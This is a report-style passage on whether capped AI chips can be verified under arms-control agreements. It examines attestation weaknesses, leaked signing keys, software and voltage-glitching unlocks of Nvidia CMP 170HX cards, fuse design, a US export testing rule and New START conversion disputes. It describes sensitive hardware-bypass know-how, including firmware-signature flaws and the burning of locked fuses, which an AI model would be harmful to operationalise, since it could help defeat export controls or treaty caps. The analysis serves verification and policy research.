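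The available remedies rely on knowing where the machine is. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says that operators can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that services have begun to verify the location of their machines, and that some are introducing lists of approved processors in secure places. This is sensible advice for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help an inspector whose concern is the company or government that runs the building.

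The threat model for Nvidia's GPUs is more useful to an inspector because it assumes a more capable owner. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may replace the GPU's stored firmware, move the GPU between virtual machines, pull it out of its slot, and intercept its traffic with the host, all of which an owner would try with a capped chip. The model excludes opening the chip package and attacks that only stop the system from working. An owner can therefore always prevent a GPU from answering, and an agreement would have to specify how many GPUs may fail to answer before this counts as a violation.

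Physical access also exposes the links between GPUs. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that GPUs in one configuration exchange data unencrypted, and that a physical attacker could read it. The reply adds that suitable equipment may be hard to get because the link technology is proprietary. This weakness might be useful for an agreement that caps links, because an inspector with the right probe could measure the traffic between GPUs without needing a report from them. There seems to be no published attempt to do this.

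Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim to show evidence of tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do, because no hardware will keep out a determined state. This standard is more realistic than perfect security, but the 2025 attacks could make it hard to meet too. If Battering RAM leaves no trace in the server, evidence of the attack would have to come from something outside the electronics, such as a seal on the server's case.

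### Stolen and misused signing keys

An attacker who steals a chipmaker's keys doesn't have to break into the chip. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and leaked company data, including two code-signing certificates. Criminals soon used them to sign malware so it would pass as Nvidia software on Windows computers. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them.

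Those certificates covered software on the host computer. There seems to be no public evidence that the keys for GPU firmware also leaked, so the theft didn't let anyone replace the firmware on an H100. But it does show that one of the most valuable companies in the industry couldn't keep all its signing keys secret, and that an expiry date does nothing if the machine checking the signature ignores it. A GPU starting up in a closed data centre can't independently check which of Nvidia's keys are still valid unless Nvidia provided fuses for cancelling old ones.

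Attestation depends on several keys, and their theft would have different consequences:

| Key | What a thief could do | How an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Write uncapped firmware that the GPU accepts | The fingerprint wouldn't match, if the code that measures the firmware is intact |
| One GPU's device key | Sign any report in that GPU's name | Only by physical examination or other tests |
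| Nvidia's certificate key | Create identities for chips that don't exist | By comparing them with a register of real chips |
| Key for the reference files | Make the fingerprint of uncapped firmware look approved | By comparing the files with copies saved earlier |

The loss of a firmware key is serious, but attestation is designed to catch its misuse. The theft of a device key is worse for the inspector because the false report carries a valid signature. A stolen device key affects one chip, while a stolen Nvidia certificate key would affect every chip that relies on it. Unlike the Windows computers of 2022, Nvidia's verification software checks for revoked certificates, but the check works only after Nvidia finds out about the theft.

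A maker's mistake can do the same damage as a theft, as Nvidia's accidental release of the RTX 3060 driver showed. If Nvidia signed uncapped firmware by mistake, attestation would reveal it, but only on chips that the inspector checked while they were running that firmware.

### Who holds the root of trust

For an H100, Nvidia puts the device key into the chip, issues the certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference files and runs the service that compares reports with those files. Intel also offers an attestation service, but it passes the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, which checks it against Nvidia's reference values. Using Intel's service therefore doesn't give the inspector an independent check of the GPU.

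This lets the maker cause both false passes and false failures. Nvidia could approve a fingerprint for firmware that lacks the cap, and every restored chip would pass. It could also revoke a compliant chip's certificate or withdraw a reference file, and the chip would fail. A government that could direct Nvidia could hide its own violations and make the other side's compliant chips look suspicious.

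China raised a related worry at the end of July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or any means of remote control. The regulator didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor. Commercial and political motives may have played a part, since China was also encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips.

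Attestation can't resolve this kind of dispute. If Nvidia's approved firmware did contain a hidden function, its fingerprint would still match the reference file, because Nvidia writes both. The fingerprint would also match if the approved firmware secretly allowed someone to lift a performance cap. A Chinese inspector would need to examine the firmware's source code, and Nvidia would have reasons to refuse, including trade secrets and the risk that reviewers would find flaws and keep them secret.

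The problem is reversed for chips made in China. An American inspector checking a Huawei accelerator in Shenzhen would depend on Huawei's keys and Huawei's account of its firmware. American inspectors would have less trouble with Nvidia chips in China, because they would trust the maker more than the owner. Each side would therefore probably accept reports from its own companies' chips abroad and doubt reports from chips the other side made and kept at home. The evidence would then be weakest for each country's largest stocks of its own chips, which matter most for a breakout.

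An agreement could limit some of the maker's power. At the start, both sides could save copies of the approved firmware, the reference files and the root certificate, and refuse any update they hadn't reviewed together. Nvidia could then no longer change the approved fingerprint on its own. But security fixes would have to wait for both governments, and owners would run firmware with known flaws in the meantime.

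For future chips, both sides could inspect the design of the root of trust. Ansari cites a proposal to use open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. A chip could also require signatures from both sides on its firmware, so that neither could approve a faster version alone. The factory might not follow the published design, so inspectors would still have to compare some finished chips with it.

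None of this changes the keys in chips that owners already have. Nvidia burned a permanent key into each H100 during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues say that only SEC2 can read it afterwards. A rival government can't check whether someone kept a copy then. If a copy exists, its holder could sign a report that the chip was capped without touching the chip, and the report would pass the checks of the register, the random number and the saved reference files.

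## Capped chips that were restored to higher performance

A forged firmware report helps an owner only if the owner can also make the chip faster. In 2026 a university researcher and several hobbyists restored higher performance to Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a 2021 cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the same GA100 die as the A100 data-centre accelerator. The first method used only software. The second, published in November, permanently changed settings that Nvidia had burned into the chip's fuses. The 170HX is a better guide to a treaty downgrade than the mining limiter on Nvidia's gaming cards, because Nvidia limited the 170HX's hardware, while the gaming-card limiter tried to recognise one program.

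### What Nvidia switched off

The GA100 die has 128 multiprocessors. Nvidia enabled 108 of them on the A100 but only 70 on the 170HX. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia made the mining cards from GA100 chips that did not meet the A100's quality standards. The cards were still expensive. *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021) described a card with 8 GB of memory and a 250-watt power rating.

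The best account of the locked card is niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review by a pseudonymous programmer who bought one for physics simulations and tested it in October 2023. Its memory ran at 1,355 GB/s, close to the specified 1,493 and nearly as fast as an A100's. Nvidia had restricted most of the rest:

- The card performed only 0.39 trillion 32-bit operations per second when it combined each multiplication with an addition, as most software does.
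- Software could use only 8 GB of memory, or 10 GB on a second version of the card.
- The connection to the host computer moved 0.85 GB/s, because it used the slowest generation of the PCI Express bus and 4 of its 16 lanes.
- The card had no direct links to other GPUs.

With the cap, the measured rate for 32-bit arithmetic was exactly 1/32 of what the enabled part of the chip could reach. Its 70 multiprocessors each have 64 units for 32-bit arithmetic, and each unit does two operations per cycle at 1.41 gigahertz. That gives 70 × 64 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 12.6 trillion operations per second. The review gives a higher uncapped figure of 25 trillion, but that is based on 128 units per multiprocessor, twice the real number.

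Multiplications and additions done separately ran at 6.3 trillion per second, the most that 4,480 units can do at one operation per cycle, so Nvidia apparently hadn't capped them. Integer arithmetic, which mining needs, ran at 62.5% of the A100's rate, about what a chip with 70 multiprocessors should deliver compared with the A100's 108.

An owner could therefore avoid much of the cap without changing the firmware, in programs that could do without the combined instruction. Changing two lines of a fluid simulation to remove that instruction raised its speed from 2,276 to 7,681 million cell updates per second, compared with 8,526 on a real A100. This worked because memory speed limits that simulation. The same change would have done little for AI training, which depends on matrix arithmetic.

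Nvidia held the card to the slowest bus generation with a fuse, circuit or firmware setting that niconiconi couldn't identify, and disabled 12 of the bus's lanes by leaving small capacitors off the circuit board. Owners could solder on the missing capacitors, but the card accepted only firmware that Nvidia had signed, and niconiconi thought it unlikely that anyone would get past the limits by modifying the firmware. That was a reasonable view in 2023, but it proved wrong in less than three years.

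### The software route

In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which describes a flaw in the GA100's security coprocessor, the small processor that checks firmware signatures. KOCPC, a Taiwanese hardware site, reports that Pry's method needed no signing key or debugging equipment and did not require opening the card. A public tool called CMPUnlocker soon made the result available to any owner.

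The tool raises the memory of cards sold with 8 GB to 64 GB, but press reports disagreed about the 10 GB version. Some gave a figure of 80 GB. Tom's Hardware found that users had confirmed only 40 GB, and DonanımHaber's Turkish report *100 dolarlık Nvidia ekran kartı yeniden doğdu* lists 40 GB among the tool's features. It adds that some cards were unstable at 80 GB and that some users had more reliable results at 32 or 40 GB. The hidden memory is sometimes defective, and a buyer can't tell in advance.

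The most detailed measurements are in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. A user there posted results for a rented server with eight unlocked cards, dated July 2026. They are unverified, but several of them agree with what the hardware should do:

| Quantity | Locked card, 2023 review | Unlocked cards, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit multiply-add (trillion/s) | 0.39 | 12.6 |
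| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion/s) | Not measured | 162.7 |
| 8-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion/s) | Not measured | 44.1 |
| Usable memory (GB) | 8 | 64 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,355 | 1,600 |
| Bus to the host | PCI Express 1.0, 4 lanes | PCI Express 1.0, 4 lanes |

The unlocked card's measured 32-bit rate was 12.6 trillion, which matches the calculated maximum for 70 multiprocessors. The software had therefore removed the 32-bit cap completely, without switching on any more multiprocessors. A reply in the same thread gives a rate of about 6.3 trillion, but that was an estimate.

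The 16-bit rate of 162.7 trillion is slightly above the 148 trillion Nvidia specifies for the H20, its export chip. The memory figure is less credible because it is 7% above the card's rated maximum. Either the tool had raised the memory's data rate or the test was inaccurate. DonanımHaber gives only 700 to 800 GB/s, which is probably wrong because it is about half of what the locked card reached.

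Some limits remained on the unlocked cards. Eight-bit arithmetic is normally twice as fast as 16-bit on this die, but on these cards it was 3.7 times slower, so KOCPC was wrong to report that Pry had removed all restrictions. The user avoided this limit by storing the model in 4-bit numbers and calculating in 16-bit ones. The tool can also raise the bus to the second PCI Express generation, but the benchmarked server hadn't used that option. According to TechRadar, the software method did not change the direct links between GPUs.

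Despite the slow bus, the eight cards ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at about 30 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each card held some of the model's layers and passed only small intermediate results to the next card. In another test, two cards shared the work within every layer of a smaller model, which requires constant exchanges, and read a prompt 2.3 to 2.8 times more slowly than when each had its own layers. Large training runs also need constant exchanges, so the surviving link cap would probably hinder training much more than text generation.

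DonanımHaber lists persistence after a restart among the tool's features. None of the press coverage gives a failure rate for the software method or mentions a fix from Nvidia.

### The hardware route

In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate went further by attacking the chip's power supply, a known technique called voltage glitching that requires physical access to the card's circuit board. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at $8 to $10. Kate had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, design the circuit board used in the attack, so such attacks may no longer require an experienced electronics designer.

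The attack let her burn fuses that Nvidia had locked against further writing. Of the ten cards she examined, nine had 80 GB of working memory and one had 64 GB. Each card had 120 to 126 working multiprocessors, more than any A100 that Nvidia sells. She left the multiprocessors that Nvidia had marked as defective switched off, because burning a fuse can't be undone.

Kate's sample is too small to show how common bad memory is. If nine out of ten cards in a random sample are sound, the true share of sound cards could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The share of cards with bad memory in her sample also isn't the failure rate of the attack. Leong warns that a mistake can permanently disable a card, but the published accounts don't say how many cards, if any, Kate lost.

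Press claims that the restored card beats an A100 rely on one test. The card reached 85.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 18% more than the roughly 72.5 trillion of a normal A100. TechRadar points out that this test used the ordinary arithmetic units, not the matrix units that perform most AI computation. The restored card's training speed therefore remains unmeasured.

Reports also conflict over whether the direct links between GPUs work. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that Kate's best card has the A100's full set of features. TechRadar's more detailed account is that the links don't fully work and need further changes to the board, which she hasn't finished. Memory error correction and splitting one GPU among several users are untested. The bus to the host can reach fourth-generation PCI Express, the same as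 the A100's, but only after additional work on the board. TechRadar's narrower account is safer to rely on, and if it is right, the restored cards still lack the connections that a large training cluster needs.

Kate told Nvidia about the flaw before publishing, and went public after another researcher had found it independently. Nvidia has not commented publicly, and it can't fix the flaw in chips it has already sold. Two people found the same flaw, which suggests that a government laboratory could have found it too, and a government would have had no reason to disclose it.

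### How fast an owner could restore a stockpile

Kate needed between one and 48 hours per card. At that rate, the 1,600 chips in the earlier breakout example would take between 1,600 and 76,800 hours of bench time. Ten benches running around the clock would take between a week and 320 days, and a hundred would take between 16 hours and 32 days. The circuit boards for a hundred benches would cost about $1,000, although skilled technicians would cost far more. Monthly inspections might interrupt a slow campaign but could miss one that finished between inspections.

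Restoring performance through software would be much quicker, since nobody would have to touch the cards. An owner could probably install the software across a data centre over the network, as operators do with driver updates.

The figures for 1,600 cards show how much labour it takes to restore them, not how much of a threat they would pose. Each restored mining card performs 162.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would take about 9,700 of them to match 1,600 H100s on paper, and without fast links they couldn't do so in practice. An agreement that capped H100s would have to assume that each restored chip provided much more computing power than a restored mining card.

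Judging by prices, owners quickly took the software route seriously. Tom's Hardware gives the CMP 170HX's launch price as $4,300, and by 2023 used cards sold for $400 to $500 in China. A user in the Nvidia forum thread recalls a price of $200 before the unlock became public and $600 on the day it did. iXBT's *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (2026) reports that sellers were asking $1,500 to $2,200 for cards that were still locked in August 2026. By November the price was between $2,500 and $3,000, while an 80 GB A100 could cost $20,000.

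Inspectors could take a sudden rise in the price of capped chips as a sign that someone has published a way to restore their performance, but this would not help them detect a method that a government keeps secret.

### What an inspector might have seen

An inspector who tested one of these cards on its owner's system would have noticed the change from the memory size alone. A test on the inspector's own host computer might have missed it. Tom's Hardware reports that even Kate's cards need the CMPUnlocker software before the driver can use the new features. If that is right, a restored card running with Nvidia's ordinary driver might still behave like a slow 8 GB card. There seems to be no published test of this, but the possibility is a reason to benchmark chips on the owner's system as well as on a clean one.

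Power readings would have helped distinguish locked from unlocked cards in some cases. The locked card drew only about 60 watts in a standard 32-bit stress test, so little that niconiconi at first suspected a hardware fault. The unlocked cards peaked at 254 watts. But a locked card could reach 180 watts in a simulation that used its memory heavily, and forum users normally ran language models on unlocked cards at 150 to 180 watts, so a power meter couldn't have distinguished the two at that level.

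Kate's method does leave permanent evidence. Software can read the GA100's 16,384 fuses to see how Nvidia configured the card. If an inspector recorded the state of every fuse when the agreement took effect, they could later detect any newly burned fuse, because the owner couldn't restore the original pattern. The owner could still slow the chip down before a visit, but couldn't hide the alteration.

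The comparison has to account for legitimate fuse changes, such as those from Nvidia's memory repairs on some newer GPUs. It also depends on an accurate reading, and an owner who controlled the chip's security coprocessor, as Pry's method allows on the GA100, might be able to make the chip report the old pattern.

### Reflashing gaming cards

Owners of Nvidia's gaming cards raised a limit more cheaply by loading firmware that Nvidia had approved for a different card. Nvidia began checking firmware signatures about a decade ago with its GeForce 900 series, using an on-chip security processor called Falcon, which belongs to the same family as Pry's target. The check stopped people from editing the firmware to change power limits, voltages and fan speeds.

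In 2023 two hobbyists independently released tools that got around some of these checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken*. OMGVflash works on the RTX 20 series and older cards, and its developer claims it can load almost any official firmware onto them. NVflashk, an altered copy of Nvidia's installation program, works on cards up to the RTX 4090. Its developer wanted to load a 1,000-watt firmware onto an Asus RTX 4090, but Nvidia's program blocked it because the firmware was for a different board.

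The headline overstates the result, because NVflashk's developer did not believe the tool could load modified firmware. The chip's signature check therefore seems to have held, at least on newer cards. Altering a program on the host computer was enough to remove the check that the firmware belonged to the board, so the chip itself evidently didn't enforce a match.

An owner could use this weakness to defeat a firmware cap without forging firmware. The 350-watt and 700-watt types of H100, for example, each need their own signed firmware. If an agreement added a capped version for one type, an owner might try to install the uncapped firmware of the other. The chip therefore has to reject every faster version, including versions for related products. Raising the minimum version number in fuses would achieve this only if all the related products shared one numbering system. Whether the H100 enforces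 such a check is not public.

This kind of reversal predates AI accelerators. Around 2010, some owners of AMD's Phenom II and Athlon II processors re-enabled disabled cores through their motherboard settings.

### Export versions

No one is publicly known to have lifted the link caps on Nvidia's A800 and H800 or the arithmetic cap on its H20. These chips matter more for an agreement than a mining card does, because companies bought them for AI work and Nvidia capped them to comply with US export controls.

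Nobody seems to have published a serious attempt that failed, either. The risk of ruining a chip may be one reason. Hobbyists could buy a 170HX for about the price of a keyboard, but companies that own H800s paid a great deal for them and need them working. Another reason may be that a company that succeeded would have little to gain from announcing it and might lose its supply of chips.

The record is also short. The A800 and H800 had reached buyers by October 2023, so their caps have gone about three years without a public break. The 170HX's cap lasted about five years, but for much of that time few people wanted the card's hidden memory. Interest grew when AI demand made memory scarce and expensive.

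The A800 looks the most vulnerable to restoration because it is essentially an A100 with slower links, so it presumably uses the GA100 die. Tom's Hardware reports that fuses on this die control the links between GPUs as well as the memory and the multiprocessors. If Nvidia used those fuses to slow the A800's links, Kate's method might restore them. Her own cards still lack fully working links, but she started from a mining card whose board was missing parts. An A800 should have a more complete board, so testing the method on one would help show whether it can restore the links.

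The H800 and H20 use a newer die, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed whether fuses, firmware or missing parts impose their limits. The H20 matters more for an agreement because it keeps the full link speed and 96 GB of memory. If firmware or reversible fuses limit its arithmetic speed, an owner who removed the limit would have something close to an H100.

### How far the evidence applies to newer chips

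The 170HX is an old design, two generations behind Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, and its flaws may not exist in later ones. Nvidia probably didn't expect anyone to spend years attacking a mining card, and it had no treaty to satisfy. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's hardware support for confidential computing began with the H100's generation, one after the 170HX's. There is no sign that the mining card could produce a signed report for an inspector to compare with an approved state.

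Attestation might have exposed Kate's change, because fuse settings appear to affect the measurements on newer GPUs. It would offer less protection against a flaw like Pry's. No published work shows that SEC2, the H100 processor that reads the device key, has the same flaw, but an owner who took control of it could perhaps both lift the cap and sign a report that the cap was still in place. The cap and the report shouldn't depend on the same component, because one flaw could then defeat both.

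In other respects, the mining card was harder to restore than a downgraded H100 would be. Nvidia capped it at the factory and could leave parts off the board, while an agreement would have to cap finished chips. The mining cards also came from dies that had failed the A100's tests, so some of the disabled memory and multiprocessors were faulty. A surplus H100 worked at full speed until its downgrade, so everything the cap disabled would probably work again.

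The attackers also had far fewer resources than the governments that might try to break an agreement. One was an academic, and another used a $10 circuit board and a handful of second-hand cards. They published what they found, which a government would not do. Public reports can therefore show that a particular cap failed, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that no determined state has defeated it.

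### Why a burned fuse should only remove capability

Kate reports that an operator can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses" on the GA100. From this she draws the design rule that burning another fuse should never make a chip less restricted. A fuse's permanence protects a cap only if burning it always makes the chip more limited.

Suppose burning a fuse switches off a block of multiprocessors. If no other fuse affects that block, the loss is permanent. But suppose the maker adds a second fuse that cancels the first, perhaps to correct mistakes at the factory. Anyone who can burn the second fuse can then restore the multiprocessors, even though the first stays burned.

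The rule can be written precisely. Let F be the set of fuses burned so far, and let P(F) be the highest performance the chip can reach with that set. A safe design satisfies

P(F with one more fuse burned) ≤ P(F)

for every possible F and every remaining fuse. Under this rule, the lock that stops owners from writing fuses no longer has to be perfect. If an owner gets past it, as Kate did, the worst that owner can do is make the chip slower or break it.

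The rule would not have stopped Pry, whose software method did not change the fuses. It also doesn't help if the chip can be made to ignore a fuse. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor for embedded computers. With physical access, they re-enabled a function that Nvidia had disabled with fuses. According to TechRadar, similar attacks have bypassed AMD's security processor and switched on paid features in Tesla cars for free. This is another reason to prefer fuses that control a circuit directly.

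Outsiders can't easily check whether an existing chip follows the rule. An inspector with the maker's tools could burn the remaining fuses on a few surplus chips, one at a time, and see whether any of them raised a limit. That would miss fuses that have an effect only in combination, and an array of 16,384 fuses has about 134 million possible pairs. The practical method is to read the maker's design documents, but Nvidia hasn't published them for the H100.

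## How governments test performance and converted weapons

No government is publicly known to have inspected a rival's capped AI chips, but two official practices are similar. Since January 2026, the United States has required laboratory tests of certain AI chips before their export to China. Under the nuclear arms treaty New START, the United States disabled missile tubes and bombers that it kept in service, and Russia said it couldn't confirm that they had been disabled.

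### The January 2026 export rule

The US government used to presume that it would deny licenses to export chips like the H200 to China. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews these applications case by case. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter must state five specifications in its application, and an independent laboratory must confirm four of them.

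| Specification | H200 | Limit in the rule | On the laboratory's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | about 15,800 | below 21,000 | Yes |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | below 6,500 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | about 1,028 GB/s | None | Yes |
| Memory inside the chip package | 141 GB | None | Yes |
| Power draw at top speed | up to 700 watts | None | No |

An H200 would have to run about a third faster than its specifications to break either limit.

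The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test there. No company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, may control it. It can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee. The rule implies that the exporter chooses the laboratory, and the exporter presumably pays it too, which gives a laboratory that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. As a safeguard, the Bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

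The laboratory has to review every shipment, but the Bureau's explanation of the rule says the laboratory may test a representative sample. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter can't set aside good chips for the test. The rule doesn't give a sample size. By the sampling formula given earlier, a perfect test of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of catching a violation if one chip in 20 was too fast, but only about a 6% chance if one in 1,000 was.

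When the laboratory is satisfied, it certifies that the exporter's description is accurate, and the exporter must send the certificate to the Bureau before the chips leave the country. The Bureau also promises to check exporters' certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", which would allow it to run its own tests but doesn't commit it to any.

### What the laboratory test establishes

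The rule requires the laboratory to confirm that each of the four specifications is "at or below" the stated value. A benchmark alone can't confirm this for the arithmetic rate, the memory bandwidth or the links, because it gives only a lower bound on what the chip can do. Examining the chip's parts or firmware settings could give an upper bound, but the rule lets the laboratory choose its method and doesn't require this examination.

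A laboratory with a poor test program would find almost any chip "at or below" its specification. Even a good program couldn't settle a close case such as AMD's MI300X. Its TPP of about 20,900 is less than half a percent under the limit, and chips of the same model differ by more than that.

These weaknesses probably matter little for the H200, because Nvidia has no declared reason to hide the chip's speed. It sells the same chip at full speed elsewhere and advertises its performance. The exporter also has to explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch, which should expose a quietly altered version. The test is probably most useful for detecting substitution. If someone packed faster chips in boxes labelled H200, a laboratory measurement of 25,000 TPP on one of them would prove that the declaration was false.

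The laboratory also doesn't have to check whether anyone could make the chip faster. That question seldom arises under this rule, which covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it. A maker therefore can't slow down a newer, faster chip to fit under the limits and apply for a licence. If the rule did admit such a chip, the laboratory would measure its capped speed, and the rule wouldn't require anyone to examine the cap.

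The Bureau's announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the testing as a check on "performance and security". But the rule includes no security test, and all four items on the laboratory's list measure performance or capacity.

Security may not be the only reason the United States tests H200 chips on its own soil. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they could go straight to China. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that sending them through an American laboratory lets the government collect a 25% tariff. They also doubt that anyone can audit the licence conditions once the chips are in China, because a buyer can redirect them or hide who uses them.

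The rule requires no further performance test after export. Its conditions on what happens later, such as limits on remote users, rely largely on the buyer's statements. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer. Reporters found no apparent activity at its listed address, which even a perfect benchmark of its chips would not have revealed.

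By contrast, the owner of downgraded chips would have a reason to make them look slow to an inspector. The inspector would also have to repeat the test for as long as the agreement lasted. China would have no reason to accept a certificate for chips in Texas from a laboratory that an American company had chosen.

### What has happened since January

On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

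Beijing was the main obstacle by then. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

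These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost almost $19 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, so the number of H200s may be even lower. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the Reuters figure is too high. Nvidia hasn't published a count.

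If the stored chips were shipped under the January rule, laboratories have certified shipments containing several hundred thousand chips. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a delivery there would need a certificate too. But there seems to be no public record of which laboratories did the work, what method they used, how many chips they sampled, or whether any shipment failed. It is also unclear whether they ran benchmarks or mostly compared the chips with Nvidia's documents.

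Cost would not have prevented proper tests. If the 600,000 chips had arrived in 60 shipments, a laboratory would have needed 18,000 chip-hours to test 300 chips from each for an hour. At the rental prices quoted earlier, that machine time would have cost $40,000 to $63,000, while the chips were worth billions.

The Bureau's second rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It amends some of the same parts of the export regulations, but the laboratory test appears to stand, because it isn't among the four main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule is mostly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It requires an export licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about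 758 H200s. The Bureau adds up the chips in linked data centres so that operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading them over several buildings.

An agreement on downgraded chips would need a similar limit on total performance. The January rule has a cruder version, which caps the TPP of a product's exports to China at half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. Both limits add up rated performance, so the totals are accurate only if each chip performs as specified. If an owner restored some chips, the total would be too low.

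### Converted weapons under New START

New START was in force between the United States and Russia from February 2011 to February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. A launcher here means a silo, a mobile launcher or a submarine launch tube.

A country could take a weapon off its count by destroying it, which the treaty called elimination, or by converting it so that it could no longer perform its nuclear role but could still be used for something else. Conversion saved money and kept useful equipment in service, as a performance cap would for an AI chip.

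The United States has both destroyed and converted nuclear delivery systems. It cut the tails off dozens of retired B-52G bombers and left the remains where Russian satellites could see them. It wanted to keep its newer B-52H bombers and its Ohio-class submarines, so it converted 41 of the bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled four of the 24 Trident launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, or 56 tubes in all. By public accounts, the Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the tube's cover shut. The Air Force removed equipment that a B-52H crew would need to use nuclear weapons.

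The treaty's protocol required that a converted weapon be incapable of its nuclear role and that the other country be able to confirm this. The converting country largely chose its own method, but it had to exhibit the first converted item of each type to the other country. Inspectors could check later items during their regular visits. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, up to eight of them of the kind that covered converted weapons.

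Both countries had to meet the limits by 5 February 2018, and on that day the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia's Foreign Ministry objected that the Americans had reached this number partly by converting Trident launchers and B-52Hs in a way that left Russia unable to confirm they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. It also complained that the United States had relabelled some training silos to keep them out of the count. Russian officials later put the disputed total at 101 (56 tubes, 41 bombers and four silos), which would bring the American total to 901.

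A Trident II missile can carry up to eight warheads, so 56 restored tubes could in principle have launched up to 448 more warheads if the United States had taken enough missiles and warheads out of storage.

The US government replied that its conversions complied with the treaty. The text largely supports this, because it requires a converted weapon to be incapable of its nuclear role but doesn't require the change to be irreversible. However, it also requires that the other country be able to confirm the result, and Russia said it couldn't.

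The disagreement was therefore more about how lasting the conversion was than about its present state. An inspector can see that a gas generator is missing and a cover is bolted down, but not how long the Navy would need to put a generator back. The same submarine had 20 working tubes that used the same parts. The treaty didn't specify how much time, money or shipyard work a reversal had to take, so both governments could describe the same tube honestly and still reach different conclusions.

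The Air Force's earlier conversion of its B-1B bombers may have been more convincing. It involved welding metal sleeves into the points where nuclear cruise missiles would attach and removing connectors from the weapon bays. The B-1B was not among the 101 disputed items. The weld may have helped, but the United States had also converted the whole B-1B fleet, so Russia didn't have to tell converted aircraft from nuclear ones.

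### How the dispute ended

The two countries discussed the conversions in the treaty's consultative commission but never announced a settlement. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 with the question still open. Both sides had paused inspections in March 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia formally barred American inspectors from its sites in August 2022, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. His main reasons concerned the war in Ukraine and American support for Kyiv, but the Foreign Ministry again listed the converted launchers and bombers among its complaints. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

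The conversion dispute did not destroy New START. Russia kept to the treaty for years after its objection and agreed to extend it. But the dispute gave Russia a lasting argument that the United States had broken the limits first, which was useful when Russia wanted to justify suspending its participation.

### What carries over to chips

Inspectors of AI chips would start from a weaker position than the Russian inspectors did. An inspector can see that a gas generator is missing but can't see a clock limit in firmware. If the cap on a chip has a software flaw, the owner could remove it by sending a file over a network, whereas the United States couldn't have restored a submarine's tubes that way. There were only 97 converted tubes and bombers, and Russia could list each one by location, but a chip agreement might cover hundreds of thousands of chips.

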